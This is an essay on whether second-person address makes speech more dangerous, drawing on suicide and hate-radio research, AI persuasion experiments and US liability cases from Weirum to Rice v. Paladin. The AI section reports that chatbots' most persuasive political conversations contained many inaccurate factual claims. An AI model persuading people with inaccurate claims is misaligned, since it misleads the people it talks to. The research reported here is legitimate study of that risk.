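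Judged by who could comply, the song's title comes closer to a real request than anything the call-taker sings. The title is a telephone number, which only a real person can dial. The call-taker's "you" is the caller in the song, and a listener has to decide to take the words personally.

The study can't show which part of the song worked, because the song combined a story of recovery, which may help by itself, with a practical instruction, a famous singer and a large television audience. As in other population studies, nobody knows whether the people counted in the figures had heard the song. To isolate the effect of second-person address, researchers would need a version that told the same story about "him" and gave the same number, released to a comparable audience.

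### Crowds and radio stations that urged harm

Leon Mann's 1981 study of "baiting crowds" is closest in content to the harmful case. Mann collected newspaper accounts of 21 episodes in which a crowd gathered as someone threatened suicide. In ten, people in the crowd jeered or urged the person to go ahead. Baiting was more common in large crowds, after dark and when the crowd was some distance from the person, all conditions that make it easier to feel anonymous.

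In these cases, people actually urged a suicidal person to die, face to face and aware of the crisis. But Mann wanted to explain why crowds behave this way, and his cases can't show what the shouting caused. They come from newspapers, which report the most dramatic episodes. A long standoff attracts a bigger crowd and may also involve someone in greater danger, so even if more people died where crowds baited them, the shouting might not be the reason. Twenty-one news stories are too few to separate these explanations.

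There is much better data on hate radio, though it involves a different act. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station RTLM urged its listeners to take part in killing the Tutsi minority. International judges later convicted some of those responsible for its broadcasts. Rwanda's hills block radio signals irregularly, so one village could receive the station while another nearby could not. In a 2014 paper, the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used this variation to compare how many people were prosecuted for genocide crimes in villages with good and bad reception. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the participation in the violence.

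The station affected organised militias more through neighbouring villages than through the villages that could hear it. This suggests that some people joined in because others nearby were doing so, not because a voice on the radio had spoken to them.

Scott Straus had already questioned the station's importance in 2007. He argued that the timing and location of the violence did not fit the idea that radio set it off, and the perpetrators he interviewed more often said that other men had recruited them face to face. In 2018, Gordon Danning objected to treating signal availability as a measure of who listened. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure, since some local courts may have pursued suspects more thoroughly than others.

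Yanagizawa-Drott's method is a reasonable answer to the worry that people in violent places were already more inclined to listen to violent radio, because it uses differences in reception caused by hills, which don't depend on politics. His estimate is also compatible with much of what Straus found, as it leaves about 90% of participation to other causes. If Straus is right about recruitment, neighbours urging people at their doors led more of them to take part than radio announcers did.

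The radio evidence is hard to apply to the question of address, mainly because the broadcasts did several things at once. They urged people to kill, spread fear and falsehoods about the Tutsi, and signalled that the authorities approved. Villages without reception missed all of this, so nobody can say what the same lies would have done without the urging. The listeners were also mostly deciding whether to attack other people, under a government that encouraged it, so we can learn little from them about how a despairing person reacts to a private message.

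A radio drama can also change behaviour without giving orders. In a study published in 2009, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year to a drama about either reconciliation or health. The reconciliation drama, which told of conflict between two fictional villages, did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it changed what they thought other people considered normal and some of what they did. When the researchers gave each group a stereo and tapes to share at the end, those who had heard the reconciliation drama were more willing to argue about the arrangements and manage them together, while the others tended to leave them to a local leader.

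Paluck's groups listened to the episodes together and discussed them, so the study did not measure a story's effect on someone listening alone. The result still weakens any simple claim that depiction influences only thoughts while directives influence actions. Both RTLM and the drama may have worked partly by changing what listeners thought their neighbours accepted.

### Conversation with AI

A chatbot can address a person as "you" and also reply to what they have just said. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiments so far, which used AI models to try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model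 (2.94 percentage points) and 52% more persuasive with another (3.60 points).

These figures imply that the written message alone moved opinions by about 7 points, while the conversation moved them by about 10, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

The same researchers tested personalisation separately by giving some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes also details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) and never more than 1 point with any method. Dialogue added about seven or eight times as much.

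Knowing the recipient may still matter. A model learns about its partner during a conversation, so the comparison measures only what a file of facts adds to that. Age and party are also far less intimate than a bereavement or an earlier suicide attempt. Francesco Salvi and colleagues, by contrast, reported in 2025 that in debates involving 900 people, GPT-4 clearly outperformed human opponents only when it had some personal details about the person it was debating.

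The advantage of dialogue may also come from the amount of material it conveys rather than from address. Conversations in the *Science* experiments lasted nine minutes on average, which gave the models time to present far more than fits in 200 words. The persuasive conversations were full of factual claims, many of them inaccurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this explanation by slowing the AI down.

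In the first study, AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited one version of the AI to replies of about 51 words, each after a wait of about 92 seconds. Its advantage over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limited AI still spoke directly to one person, answered what that person said, and kept conversations going just as long, but it could no longer supply as much information.

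An instruction to die contains almost no information, so it should have little effect if people respond only to facts. But Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that opinions and actions respond to different things. Their AI models urged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from tree protection to child poverty, by entering their names and email addresses. A short conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

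The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the eight strategies in the second study, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes and the worst way to get them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a model free to mix all of the strategies raised it by 23.7.

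This is the best evidence that urging can work on people who have been given little new to think about. It doesn't isolate the effect of direct address, because an AI spoke directly to both groups. The AI made a request of one group and discussed neutral subjects, such as recycling, with the control group. The researchers also didn't compare the conversations with a written appeal, so a good leaflet might have had some of the same effect.

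The petition conversations worked mainly on people who already supported the cause, which is troubling if the pattern extends to self-harm. Someone who has been thinking about suicide for months may need less persuading than someone who has never considered it, just as a supporter may need only a prompt to sign. But the participants were paid to talk to the AI, and signing took only a few moments and little effort. The researchers doubt that the results can simply be extended to weightier choices such as whether to get vaccinated, and deciding whether to go on living differs from signing a petition much more than that choice does.

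## When have American broadcasters, publishers and musicians been liable?

Courts have had to decide cases without experiments that isolate the effect of being addressed. For decades, Americans have sued broadcasters, publishers and musicians over deaths and injuries, and most have lost. Many of these are copycat cases, in which the plaintiff claims someone imitated an act that a film, song, book or broadcast described or depicted. Plaintiffs usually allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Defendants usually rely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. It applies in private lawsuits too, because a court uses state power when it orders a speaker to pay damages.

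### A car chase and a television film

In July 1970, the rock station KHJ had 48% of the teenage radio audience in Los Angeles and wanted a larger share. It sent a disc jockey known as The Real Don Steele around the city in a red car and announced where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet some condition, such as answering a question, won cash and a short interview on air. In one announcement, the station jokingly warned people to get their kids out of the street.

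Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, each arrived too late at one stop and decided to follow Steele's car to the next. They competed for position behind him at up to 80 miles an hour, while the station announced that he was heading for Thousand Oaks and might stop on the way. When Steele left the freeway, one of them forced another car onto the centre divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner told a passing officer, drove on, found Steele and collected a prize.

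The driver's wife and children won a $300,000 verdict against Baime and the station, and the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld it. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), Justice Mosk treated the broadcasts much like any other careless act. The station could have foreseen that young listeners would race, since Steele had noticed cars following him before. The contest risked death or serious injury, and a different kind of contest could have entertained listeners without that risk. The teenagers' recklessness didn't excuse the station, because the broadcasts had created the risk that they would drive that way.

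The station's owner warned that shops would now be liable whenever customers hurried to a sale. Mosk answered that haste is incidental to a sale, whereas KHJ had set up a race on public streets and sped it up with "repeated importuning". He briefly dismissed the free-speech defence, writing that the First Amendment does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Even Scanlon's early, very broad principle might not have protected the station, because a prize gives people a new reason to act.

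The second case began in September 1974, when NBC showed *Born Innocent*, a drama about a girl in a state institution, at 8 p.m. In one scene, other girls rape her. Four days after the broadcast, according to the lawsuit, several minors attacked a nine-year-old girl in a similar way on a San Francisco beach. Her lawyers alleged that the attackers had watched and discussed the scene, that NBC knew of research on violence and children, and that it had shown the film without a proper warning in order to attract the largest possible audience.

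At trial, the girl's lawyer told the jury that he would prove negligence but not incitement. He described incitement as telling, encouraging, directing or advising someone to act, and said NBC had done none of those things. The judge then ended the case, and the California Court of Appeal agreed that the girl could win only by meeting the *Brandenburg* test for incitement.

Her lawyers had relied on the verdict against KHJ. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), Justice Christian replied that KHJ was liable for "urging listeners to act in an inherently dangerous manner", while the girl's attackers had allegedly acted only "on the stimulus of the broadcast". On this reasoning, a broadcaster that didn't urge people to act wouldn't be liable, even if its broadcast was as dangerous as KHJ's and the danger as easy to foresee. Since the lawyer had conceded the point, the court didn't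 have to decide whether a drama could ever encourage viewers to commit a crime.

The girl's lawyers also proposed a compromise that would fully protect news and documentaries but not fiction. Christian refused, quoting a 1948 Supreme Court opinion: "What is one man's amusement, teaches another's doctrine." A child might also copy something in a news report. Research on suicide gives another reason to reject the proposal. The evidence of harm is better for news than for fiction, so a law that followed it would protect a report of a celebrity's suicide less than a television drama.

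### A balloon trick

The difference between urging and stimulus doesn't explain every result. In February 1978, Craig Shannon, an 11-year-old boy in Georgia, was watching *The Mickey Mouse Club*. The law review article *Tort Liability for Media Speech* describes a case with matching facts, where a programme told a child to blow up a balloon with a small metal pellet inside. The balloon burst and blinded the child in one eye.

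In 1980, Judge Smith of the Georgia Court of Appeals allowed Shannon's negligence claim to go ahead. The Georgia Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year in *Walt Disney Productions v. Shannon*. It accepted that the programme had invited children to do something with a foreseeable risk of injury, but required a "clear and present danger", an older and stricter standard from cases about political speech. It thought a lower standard would discourage too much speech.

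The programme sincerely invited children to try the trick, and only real viewers could accept the invitation. A child who went to find a balloon had understood the programme correctly. A balloon trick is probably much less likely to hurt anyone than a car race for money, but the two courts also asked different questions. If Shannon had lived in California, he might well have been able to take his case to a jury.

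### Why a song is not a command

John McCollum, a 19-year-old Californian who drank too much and had serious emotional problems, died by suicide in October 1984 after an evening listening to records by the rock singer Ozzy Osbourne. His parents sued Osbourne and his record company, CBS. Justice Croskey set out their allegations in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), and they included almost every feature of harmful address. The parents said that Osbourne often spoke to the listener as "you", had a "special relationship" with his fans, and sought an audience that he and CBS knew included troubled adolescents.

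They also alleged that the song "Suicide Solution" urged listeners to kill themselves. They said that during a 28-second instrumental break, a voice sang at one and a half times the normal speed of speech and told the listener to "try it", in words missing from the lyrics printed on the album cover. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Suit Alleges 'Hidden' Osbourne Suicide Lyrics* that Osbourne's lawyer denied the song contained any hidden lyrics. But because the judge had dismissed the suit before trial, the appeal court had to assume that the parents' allegations were true.

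The parents still lost. The appeal court found nothing to show that Osbourne wanted his listeners to die. If he was expressing the view that suicide is an acceptable way out of an unbearable life, he was free to do so. The court also found that the songs, even taken literally, contained no command to do anything at a particular time. Earlier that evening McCollum had played the song whose instrumental break contains words that might seem to be such a command, but the court pointed out that he was listening to a different album when he died.

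Croskey wrote more generally that reasonable people understand lyrics and poems as "figurative expressions" and don't mistake them for "literal commands or directives to immediate action". This is right about most songs. Singers often give orders, but when a man in a song begs "you" not to leave him, a listener doesn't think he is asking her to stay. Like readers of a story, listeners usually imagine a character addressing someone else.

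CBS's lawyers argued that holding Ozzy Osbourne liable for a listener's suicide would threaten much of literature. They said he was no more responsible for his listeners than Shakespeare was for people who heard Hamlet's soliloquy, or Tolstoy for people who read about Anna Karenina's death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Claiming Ozzy Osbourne Song Led to Suicide Dismissed* (1986).

Croskey probably went too far in suggesting that no rational person could take a lyric as a call to act. A union song can be a sincere request to join the union, and Logic's song about a suicide crisis line had a working phone number as its title. The better argument is that nothing about the setting of "Suicide Solution" suggested that Osbourne was making a real request. *Do Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest Contribute to the Market Place of Ideas?* (Fitzer, 1991) adds that listeners decide when to play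 a record, so a singer can hardly use one to demand immediate action.

For a singer with a mass audience, the court relied on how a reasonable listener would understand the words, even though the parents could object that their son was not an average listener and that Osbourne knew he had fans like him. It said that making artists limit their work for the sake of emotionally troubled people is "simply not acceptable to a free and democratic society". It also contrasted recorded music with KHJ's live appeals to people who were already driving. A singer who said the same words to one distressed fan backstage could not have used either argument.

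### Messages that nobody can hear

Michael Waller, a teenager in Georgia, died by suicide in 1986, and his parents also blamed "Suicide Solution". They first alleged that listeners could hear the song's instructions, but later claimed that the words were a subliminal message, which people take in without being aware of it.

This change helped them in one respect, because Judge Fitzpatrick, in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), thought that music with a real subliminal message would deserve little or no protection. A Nevada court had already taken a similar view in a case against the band Judas Priest. According to Fitzer, the court reasoned that people can't debate a message they don't know they are receiving, that they have a right to refuse unwanted speech, and that their privacy outweighs the speaker's freedom. But the Nevada judge later ruled for the band because the families hadn't shown that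 anyone had deliberately put messages on the record.

A subliminal command is meant to go unnoticed, so the hearer can't consider it as they would a request. These judges were prepared to protect an open argument for suicide but not a hidden instruction, which suggests they cared whether the listener could judge the message and reject it. The choice view rests on the same idea.

The Wallers' evidence was weak. They said only the master tapes could prove their claim, and Osbourne's side handed them over. One of the Wallers' experts concluded that the words were audible but hard to make out, so they weren't subliminal. The other, a computer science lecturer with no experience of recording music, slowed the song down and listened to it. She called the words subliminal because people could barely hear them. Fitzpatrick compared finding messages in such sounds to "spotting objects in cloud formations".

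The remaining question was whether the song was incitement. Fitzpatrick found no sign that Osbourne had directed it at "any particular person or group of persons", a point he took from *Hess*, the case about the antiwar demonstrator. He also found no evidence that Osbourne intended suicides or that the song was likely to cause them immediately. At most, the song presented suicide as an option in some circumstances, which is different from encouraging someone to choose it. The judge called it arguably "irresponsible and callous" for a musician with so many teenage fans to portray suicide as anything other than a tragedy, but said his own opinion of the music was irrelevant.

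A federal appeals court upheld the ruling without giving reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *Pop/Rock* (October 1992) reported that the US Supreme Court had refused to revive this lawsuit or a second one from Georgia against Osbourne.

### "Don't try this"

In other cases, the audience heard or read a warning. In May 1979, the stuntman Dar Robinson helped Johnny Carson perform a mock execution on *The Tonight Show*. Robinson told viewers that this was "not something that you want to go and try", and the audience laughed. He added that he knew someone who had nearly broken his neck doing something similar. Several hours after the stunt, Nicky DeFilippo, aged 13, was found dead in front of a television still tuned to the same channel. His parents sued for $10 million, alleging that he had been copying Carson.

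The Rhode Island Supreme Court dismissed their claim in *DeFilippo v. National Broadcasting Co., Inc.* (Murray, 1982). Justice Murray observed that, as far as the court knew, no other viewer had copied the stunt. The warning hadn't stopped Nicky, but it might have stopped other children. If one boy's reaction were enough for liability, broadcasters would remove anything that a viewer might imitate. Murray limited the ruling to its facts and did not decide how to treat a broadcaster that explicitly incites people.

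Murray also adjusted the incitement test without comment, replacing *Brandenburg*'s "lawless action" with "immediate harmful conduct", which covers an accident that breaks no law. This makes the test easier to apply to suicides and copied stunts, but it is unclear whether the US Supreme Court would accept the change.

*Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987) concerned an article about a dangerous sexual practice. Hustler included an editor's note telling readers not to attempt it, and warned repeatedly in the article that it could kill them. A 14-year-old boy died doing it, and a friend found him with the magazine open at his feet. A jury found that Hustler had incited him, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict because it could not read the article as encouraging the practice. The court also doubted whether the idea of incitement, which grew out of concern about crowds, applies to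 someone reading alone.

Broadcasters can win such cases without having given a warning, as NBC did in *Olivia N.*, where the broadcast allegedly had no proper warning. But a warning makes it much harder to argue that the speaker was urging the audience to act. It shouldn't always be decisive, because a presenter could tell viewers not to try something while making it obvious that he hoped they would. Robinson's warning seems to have been sincere, even though the audience found it funny.

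### A film allegedly meant to be copied

*Byers v. Edmondson* arose after Sarah Edmondson shot Patsy Byers, a shop worker in Louisiana, in March 1995 and left her paralysed. Edmondson and her boyfriend had watched *Natural Born Killers*, Oliver Stone's film about a murderous couple. Byers sued Stone and the studio as well as the attackers, alleging that the film-makers had intended some viewers to commit similar crimes.

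In 1998, a Louisiana appeal court let the suit continue because, at that stage, it had to treat the allegation about intent as true. It drew on *Rice v. Paladin*, a recent case about the publisher of a murder manual. Four years later, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court watched the film and dismissed the claim. It accepted that the film might have inspired the couple, but found that it didn't tell anybody to do what they did.

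The 1998 ruling alarmed film companies because anybody can allege a bad intention, and a company may then spend years disproving it. The 2002 ruling removed some of that worry because the court looked for encouragement in the film itself. But under that approach, a director who secretly hoped for copycat crimes would probably escape liability if the film contained no encouragement.

### A contest at the radio station

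The second successful claim against a broadcaster also arose from a contest. In January 2007, a Sacramento station owned by a subsidiary of Entercom invited listeners to its premises to compete for a Nintendo Wii console by drinking the most water without going to the toilet. A caller warned the presenters on air that drinking too much water can be fatal, but they continued the contest. Jennifer Strange, a 28-year-old mother of three, took part and died within hours.

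In 2009, a jury found the subsidiary negligent and awarded Strange's husband and children about $16.6 million. It did not find the parent company liable or blame Strange. The presenters were running an event with the contestants in front of them and had just heard about the danger, though nobody suggested that they wanted her to die. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, but this one fits well with *Weirum*.

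### What the successful cases have in common

The column for intent in the table gives the speaker's apparent purpose or what the plaintiffs alleged about it.

| Case | Form of address | Urging | Intent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Weirum* (1975) | Live announcements to radio listeners | Yes, to reach a disc jockey first | To attract an audience | Liable, $300,000 |
| *Shannon* (1981) | Television programme speaking to children | Yes, to try a trick | To entertain | Not liable |
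| *Olivia N.* (1981) | None, a television drama | No, as counsel conceded | To attract an audience, allegedly | Not liable |
| *DeFilippo* (1982) | Remarks to a television audience | No, a warning | Recklessness alleged | Not liable |
| *Herceg* (1987) | Magazine article with a note to readers | No, a warning | Stated aim was education | Jury verdict overturned |
| *McCollum* (1988) | Songs that often used "you" | Alleged, in unclear lyrics | Harmful intent alleged | Not liable |
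| *Waller* (1991) | The same song | Alleged, in a hidden message | No evidence of harmful intent | Not liable |
| *Byers* (1998, 2002) | None, a cinema film | None in the film | Wish for imitation alleged | Allowed to continue, then dismissed |
| Entercom (2009) | Speech to contestants, in person and on air | Yes, to keep drinking | To entertain | Liable, about $16.6 million |

In both successful cases, the broadcaster urged real people to do a specific, dangerous thing immediately and offered them a prize for it. Using "you" did not make anyone liable, and neither did knowing that some of the audience was vulnerable. The broadcasters did not need to intend harm to be liable. In *Weirum*, KHJ wanted people to hurry and was careless about how they would do it. Neither verdict depended on incitement in the *Brandenburg* sense, although Murray described *Weirum* as a case of "explicit incitement".

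The prizes also made these broadcasts part of contests, which involved more than speech. Mosk compared KHJ's contest with a 1925 Utah case in which an ice cream company threw candy from a parade float and children running for it injured a spectator. The company didn't need to say anything to cause that injury, and the water-drinking contest would have been just as dangerous off the air. The McCollums' claim, by contrast, depended entirely on the song.

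*Shannon* fits the pattern poorly, because the programme urged children to do something specific and the boy still lost his case. The pattern is therefore a tendency among courts in different states, not a settled national rule. These nine cases are also only the well-known ones, and they leave out claims that defendants settled privately.

Another Rhode Island case suggests that a broadcaster has less protection when it deals with one person. A television reporter telephoned a suicidal man named Clift at his home, and the station broadcast the interview. Clift then killed himself. The same court that had ruled against the DeFilippos decided that a jury should consider whether the interview had produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, according to the American Journalism Review's *First Amendment Watch* column. The reporter hadn't urged Clift to die, but he had chosen to speak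 to him and knew he was in crisis. Carson could not have known that any particular viewer was.

### Would negligence protect people better?

Olivia N.'s lawyers argued that a broadcaster should be liable for carelessness even if it incited nobody. Their argument has a lot of merit. The *Brandenburg* test depends on what the speaker intended, so a broadcaster that ignores an obvious danger to children can escape liability if it didn't intend them to be hurt, and the injured child bears the loss. Negligence law also leaves room for valuable work, since Mosk weighed how grave and likely the danger was against the usefulness of what the station was doing.

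Courts have mostly replied that fear of lawsuits would lead to self-censorship. Christian thought networks would avoid controversial subjects, and adults might be left with only what is "fit for children". Murray ranked viewers' right to receive ideas above broadcasters' right to choose programmes. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a teenager convicted of murder sued all three major networks over the violence he had watched. The judge dismissed the suit because he could not define a duty to avoid upsetting any "susceptible" person. It is hard to see which programmes the networks should have dropped.

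The reply depends on juries making mistakes. If they always weighed risks and benefits correctly, a careful broadcaster with a worthwhile programme would have little to fear. But a jury that has just heard about a dead child may give little weight to the value of a heavy metal album, and in *Herceg* the appeal court worried that the majority's moral taste would decide which speech was worth protecting. Even a small chance of a large award can deter a release. Suppose a record would earn its company $100,000 but carried a 2% chance of a mistaken $10 million verdict. The expected loss would be $200,000, twice what the record would earn, so the company wouldn't release it. Fitzer expects new musicians to suffer most, because their records may not cover their production costs.

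Still, the courts treated this effect as obvious and offered little evidence of its size. Some self-censorship is also harmless or even good, as when a journalist leaves out a method of suicide. *Weirum* doesn't seem to have deterred California's radio stations from holding contests, since one held the water-drinking contest 32 years later.

A narrower rule would apply negligence only when a speaker urges real people to do a specific and physically dangerous act. It would cover both radio contests, and probably the balloon trick, but not films, songs or news reports unless they contained a genuine request. It would suppress little speech, because a presenter who wants children to try something can first check that it is safe. But it wouldn't have helped Olivia N., whose lawyers never claimed that NBC had urged anyone to act.

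Families in suicide cases would also have to prove causation, and population figures alone are rarely enough. Evidence about the person, such as which records he played the night he died, might show only that he was in despair and chose music that matched his mood. Causation was clearer in *Weirum*, where nobody doubted why two teenagers were chasing a red car.

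## Why could the publisher of a murder manual be sued?

In 1997, a federal appeals court let the relatives of three murder victims sue Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher in Colorado, on the theory that it had deliberately helped the killer. Paladin had published *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* (1983), which contained 130 pages of instructions on murder for money. Most families in copycat cases had argued instead that a broadcaster or musician was careless.

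### Three killings and a list of concessions

On the night of 3 March 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry. Trevor was quadriplegic and had about $2 million in trust from a settlement for his injuries, which Lawrence would receive if Trevor and Mildred both died. Juries convicted both men of murder. Perry had bought *Hit Man* from Paladin and followed more than 20 of its instructions, according to Mental Floss' *Strong Words*.

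The families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, which means helping or encouraging someone to commit them. Paladin asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that the First Amendment protected it whatever the facts were. To let the judge decide that question alone, the two sides agreed on a list of facts. Paladin conceded that:

- it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals;
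- it had both known and intended that they would use the book, "upon receipt", to plan and carry out murders for hire;
- by selling Perry the book, it had assisted him in these murders.

Paladin made these concessions only for that motion and could dispute them all at trial. It also kept the right to argue that its words were neither aimed at immediate crime nor likely to cause it. The families conceded, on the same terms, that Paladin had also marketed the book to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasise about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had not known of the plan to kill the Horns. Hauprich suggests in *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* that Paladin may have conceded so much out of "arrogance fueled by its faith in the First Amendment".

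The tactic worked at first, and Judge Alexander Williams dismissed the suit in August 1996 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *'Hit man manual' publisher wins dismissal in murder case*, 1996). He found the book "morally repugnant" but held that it taught murder without inciting it. It did not command anyone to kill immediately, and Perry killed about a year after buying it. Williams also accepted that a notice saying the book was for information only was an attempt to dissuade readers from murder.

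If the *Brandenburg* test for incitement applied, Williams was probably right. Perry killed his victims more than 13 months after he ordered the book, so the murders are hard to call imminent. It would also have been difficult to show that the book was likely to cause a murder. Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies, so even ten murders would have been only one for every 1,300 copies. The families needed a court to hold that the test didn't apply.

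### Why helping differs from advocating

The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals allowed the suit to proceed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). Judge Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue that breaking the law is justified, not people who teach others how to commit a crime. District Judge Williams had treated all teaching as protected, but the Supreme Court had referred only to "mere abstract teaching" of the moral case for violence.

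Luttig relied on earlier cases about more ordinary crimes. In one, a man who spoke at tax protests could claim free speech protection for his general complaints that taxes were unfair, but not for helping people prepare false returns. In another, a man had sold instructions by mail for making illegal drugs, and the court held that putting them in print did not automatically give him a defence. Imminence matters little in such cases, because a person can help with a crime long before it happens. Scanlon drew a similar line in his early theory of free speech, which made an exception for nerve gas recipes.

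In a footnote, Luttig added that the families could go to trial even under the *Brandenburg* test, because Paladin had conceded that criminals would use the book "upon receipt". This argument is the weakest part of the opinion, because a criminal can start planning the day a book arrives and kill someone a year later. Paladin had also expressly reserved its argument about imminence.

### What the second person added

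The instructions were enough to show assistance, but the families probably also had to show encouragement. Under Maryland criminal law, a person who has made no prior agreement with the criminal is an accomplice only if they "in some way advocate or encourage" the crime. Luttig thought the rule for civil suits was generally the same. Paladin had made no agreement with Perry, so the way the manual addressed its readers mattered.

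Luttig found that the book encouraged its reader through "powerful prose in the second person and imperative voice". He described it as addressing the reader "like a parent to a child" and dealing in turn with each reason the reader might have not to kill, including the value of human life, guilt and the fear of arrest. A jury could conclude that the book had given Perry encouragement as well as information.

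But Luttig's phrase covers different kinds of sentences. A cookbook's instruction to beat the eggs tells people who already want a cake what to do next, without urging anyone to bake one. Many of the manual's imperatives work the same way. The reassurance is closer to urging, because it concerns whether to kill at all.

The longest passage Luttig cited as encouragement contains no imperatives. It tells "you" how you felt after your first murder. Few readers can have committed one, so the "you" is fictional, like the "you" in novels written as self-help guides. A reader could enjoy the passage as a story or treat it as a preview of his own future. Luttig took it to show a "criminal partnership" between the book and readers who murder.

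The families did not have to prove that this prose changed Perry's mind. He had already served time for armed robbery, and Horn was paying him, so he may have needed only the instructions. At this stage, the court was deciding only what a reasonable jury could find. The encouraging passages also gave the families evidence of what Paladin wanted.

### Proving intent without the concessions

Paladin had tried to soften its main concession by explaining that it "intended" murderers to use the book only in the sense that it knew some would. Williams accepted this, but Luttig held that one side couldn't rewrite an agreed statement alone. He then gave four grounds on which, taken together, a jury could find intent even without the concession:

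1. **Declared purpose.** The subtitle presents the book as a technical manual, and the author calls it "an instruction book on murder".
2. **Promotion of murder.** Even if the law couldn't punish the promotion by itself, a jury could use it as evidence of why Paladin published the book.
3. **Marketing.** Paladin sold the book mostly through a catalogue that customers had to request. A jury could find that it reached only a small, self-selected group, and that the catalogue's phrase "For academic study only!" was sarcastic.
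4. **No other genuine use.** A jury could reject Paladin's claims that the book informed the police and entertained law-abiding readers.

The first two grounds are the strongest, but they concern the author's words. A jury would still have to decide whether the publisher shared the author's purpose. The third stretches the idea of targeting. Luttig thought a jury could treat Paladin like a publisher that handed the book to particular people it knew were interested in murder, but 13,000 buyers can't all have been aspiring contract killers. Paladin's lawyers called most of the company's customers "Walter Mitty types", after James Thurber's timid daydreamer, and they were probably right. The fourth ground has the same problem, because daydreaming about crime is a lawful use of a book.

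### Why a thriller is different

Many news and entertainment companies, including *The New York Times*, ABC and Disney, supported Paladin because they feared that publishers and film-makers would become liable whenever someone copied a crime they had described or shown. Luttig replied that a copycat criminal misuses the work, whereas Perry had used the manual as intended. He added that a film normally has an obvious purpose, such as entertainment, and that the context in which it shows a crime would "negate a purpose" to help anyone commit one. He assumed that news reports could never count as aiding and abetting, however explicit they were. He also thought that claims over manuals for lawful activities would rarely reach a jury, because foreseeing that someone might misuse the information would not be enough to make a publisher liable.

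*Can a Book Murder?*, a column in The Village Voice, argues that the ruling was no danger to free speech. Its writer sat on the steering committee of the Reporters Committee and was the only member to dissent publicly from its support for Paladin.

The difference between a manual and a thriller is less clear if the manual's narrator is invented. The author wrote as "Rex Feral", a professional killer passing on his experience. Mental Floss reports that court records later showed the author was a mother of two with no apparent history as an assassin. According to a popular story, she first offered the material as a novel and rewrote it as a manual to suit Paladin's list. The story may be true, but neither the agreed facts nor Luttig's opinion mentions it.

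Either way, the hit man seems to have been a character, like Dr Watson. In a related argument, Paladin told the Supreme Court that the book resembled "a comic book more than a 'technical manual'" (Los Angeles Times, 1998). But an invented narrator doesn't make the instructions fictional, because real readers could follow them.

The families would have had a much harder case if the same details had appeared in a novel, because it would have been sold as entertainment and not presented as a guide to murder. Perry might have found the details just as useful. The rule therefore exempts some dangerous books from liability, but it also protects a novelist who researches a murder carefully without wanting anyone to commit one.

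### If the manual had said "he"

If an editor had replaced each "you" with "he" and turned every instruction into a description of what a professional killer does, the information would have been just as useful to Perry. Paladin's catalogue, its concessions and the book's declared purpose would have been the same, so the families would still have had nearly all of their evidence of assistance and intent.

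If the manual had been written in the third person, the families would have lost some of their evidence of encouragement, since a man who reads that "he" felt no guilt learns nothing about himself. But third-person praise can also encourage people, and Maryland law covers encouragement "by any means". The families would therefore probably still have won the appeal, though Paladin would have had a better argument at trial.

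Removing the practical information but keeping every "you" would have mattered more. The book would then have been an ugly monologue in favour of murder, and *Brandenburg* would probably have protected it because it would have given no practical help and called for no crime at any particular time.

### A settlement before trial

The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998. The two sides settled just before a jury trial due to begin in May 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*. The families received several million dollars, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book and to donate to two charities of the families' choice. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) put the rumoured sum at about $5 million.

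Paladin said its insurance company had made the decision in order to avoid the cost of a trial and appeals. One of its lawyers, Lee Levine, thought insurers were probably also wary of facing a jury a month after the Columbine school shooting. No jury ever decided whether Paladin had meant to help murderers. Press reports called the case the first in which an American publisher was held liable for a reader's crime, but it was more accurately the first in which one paid.

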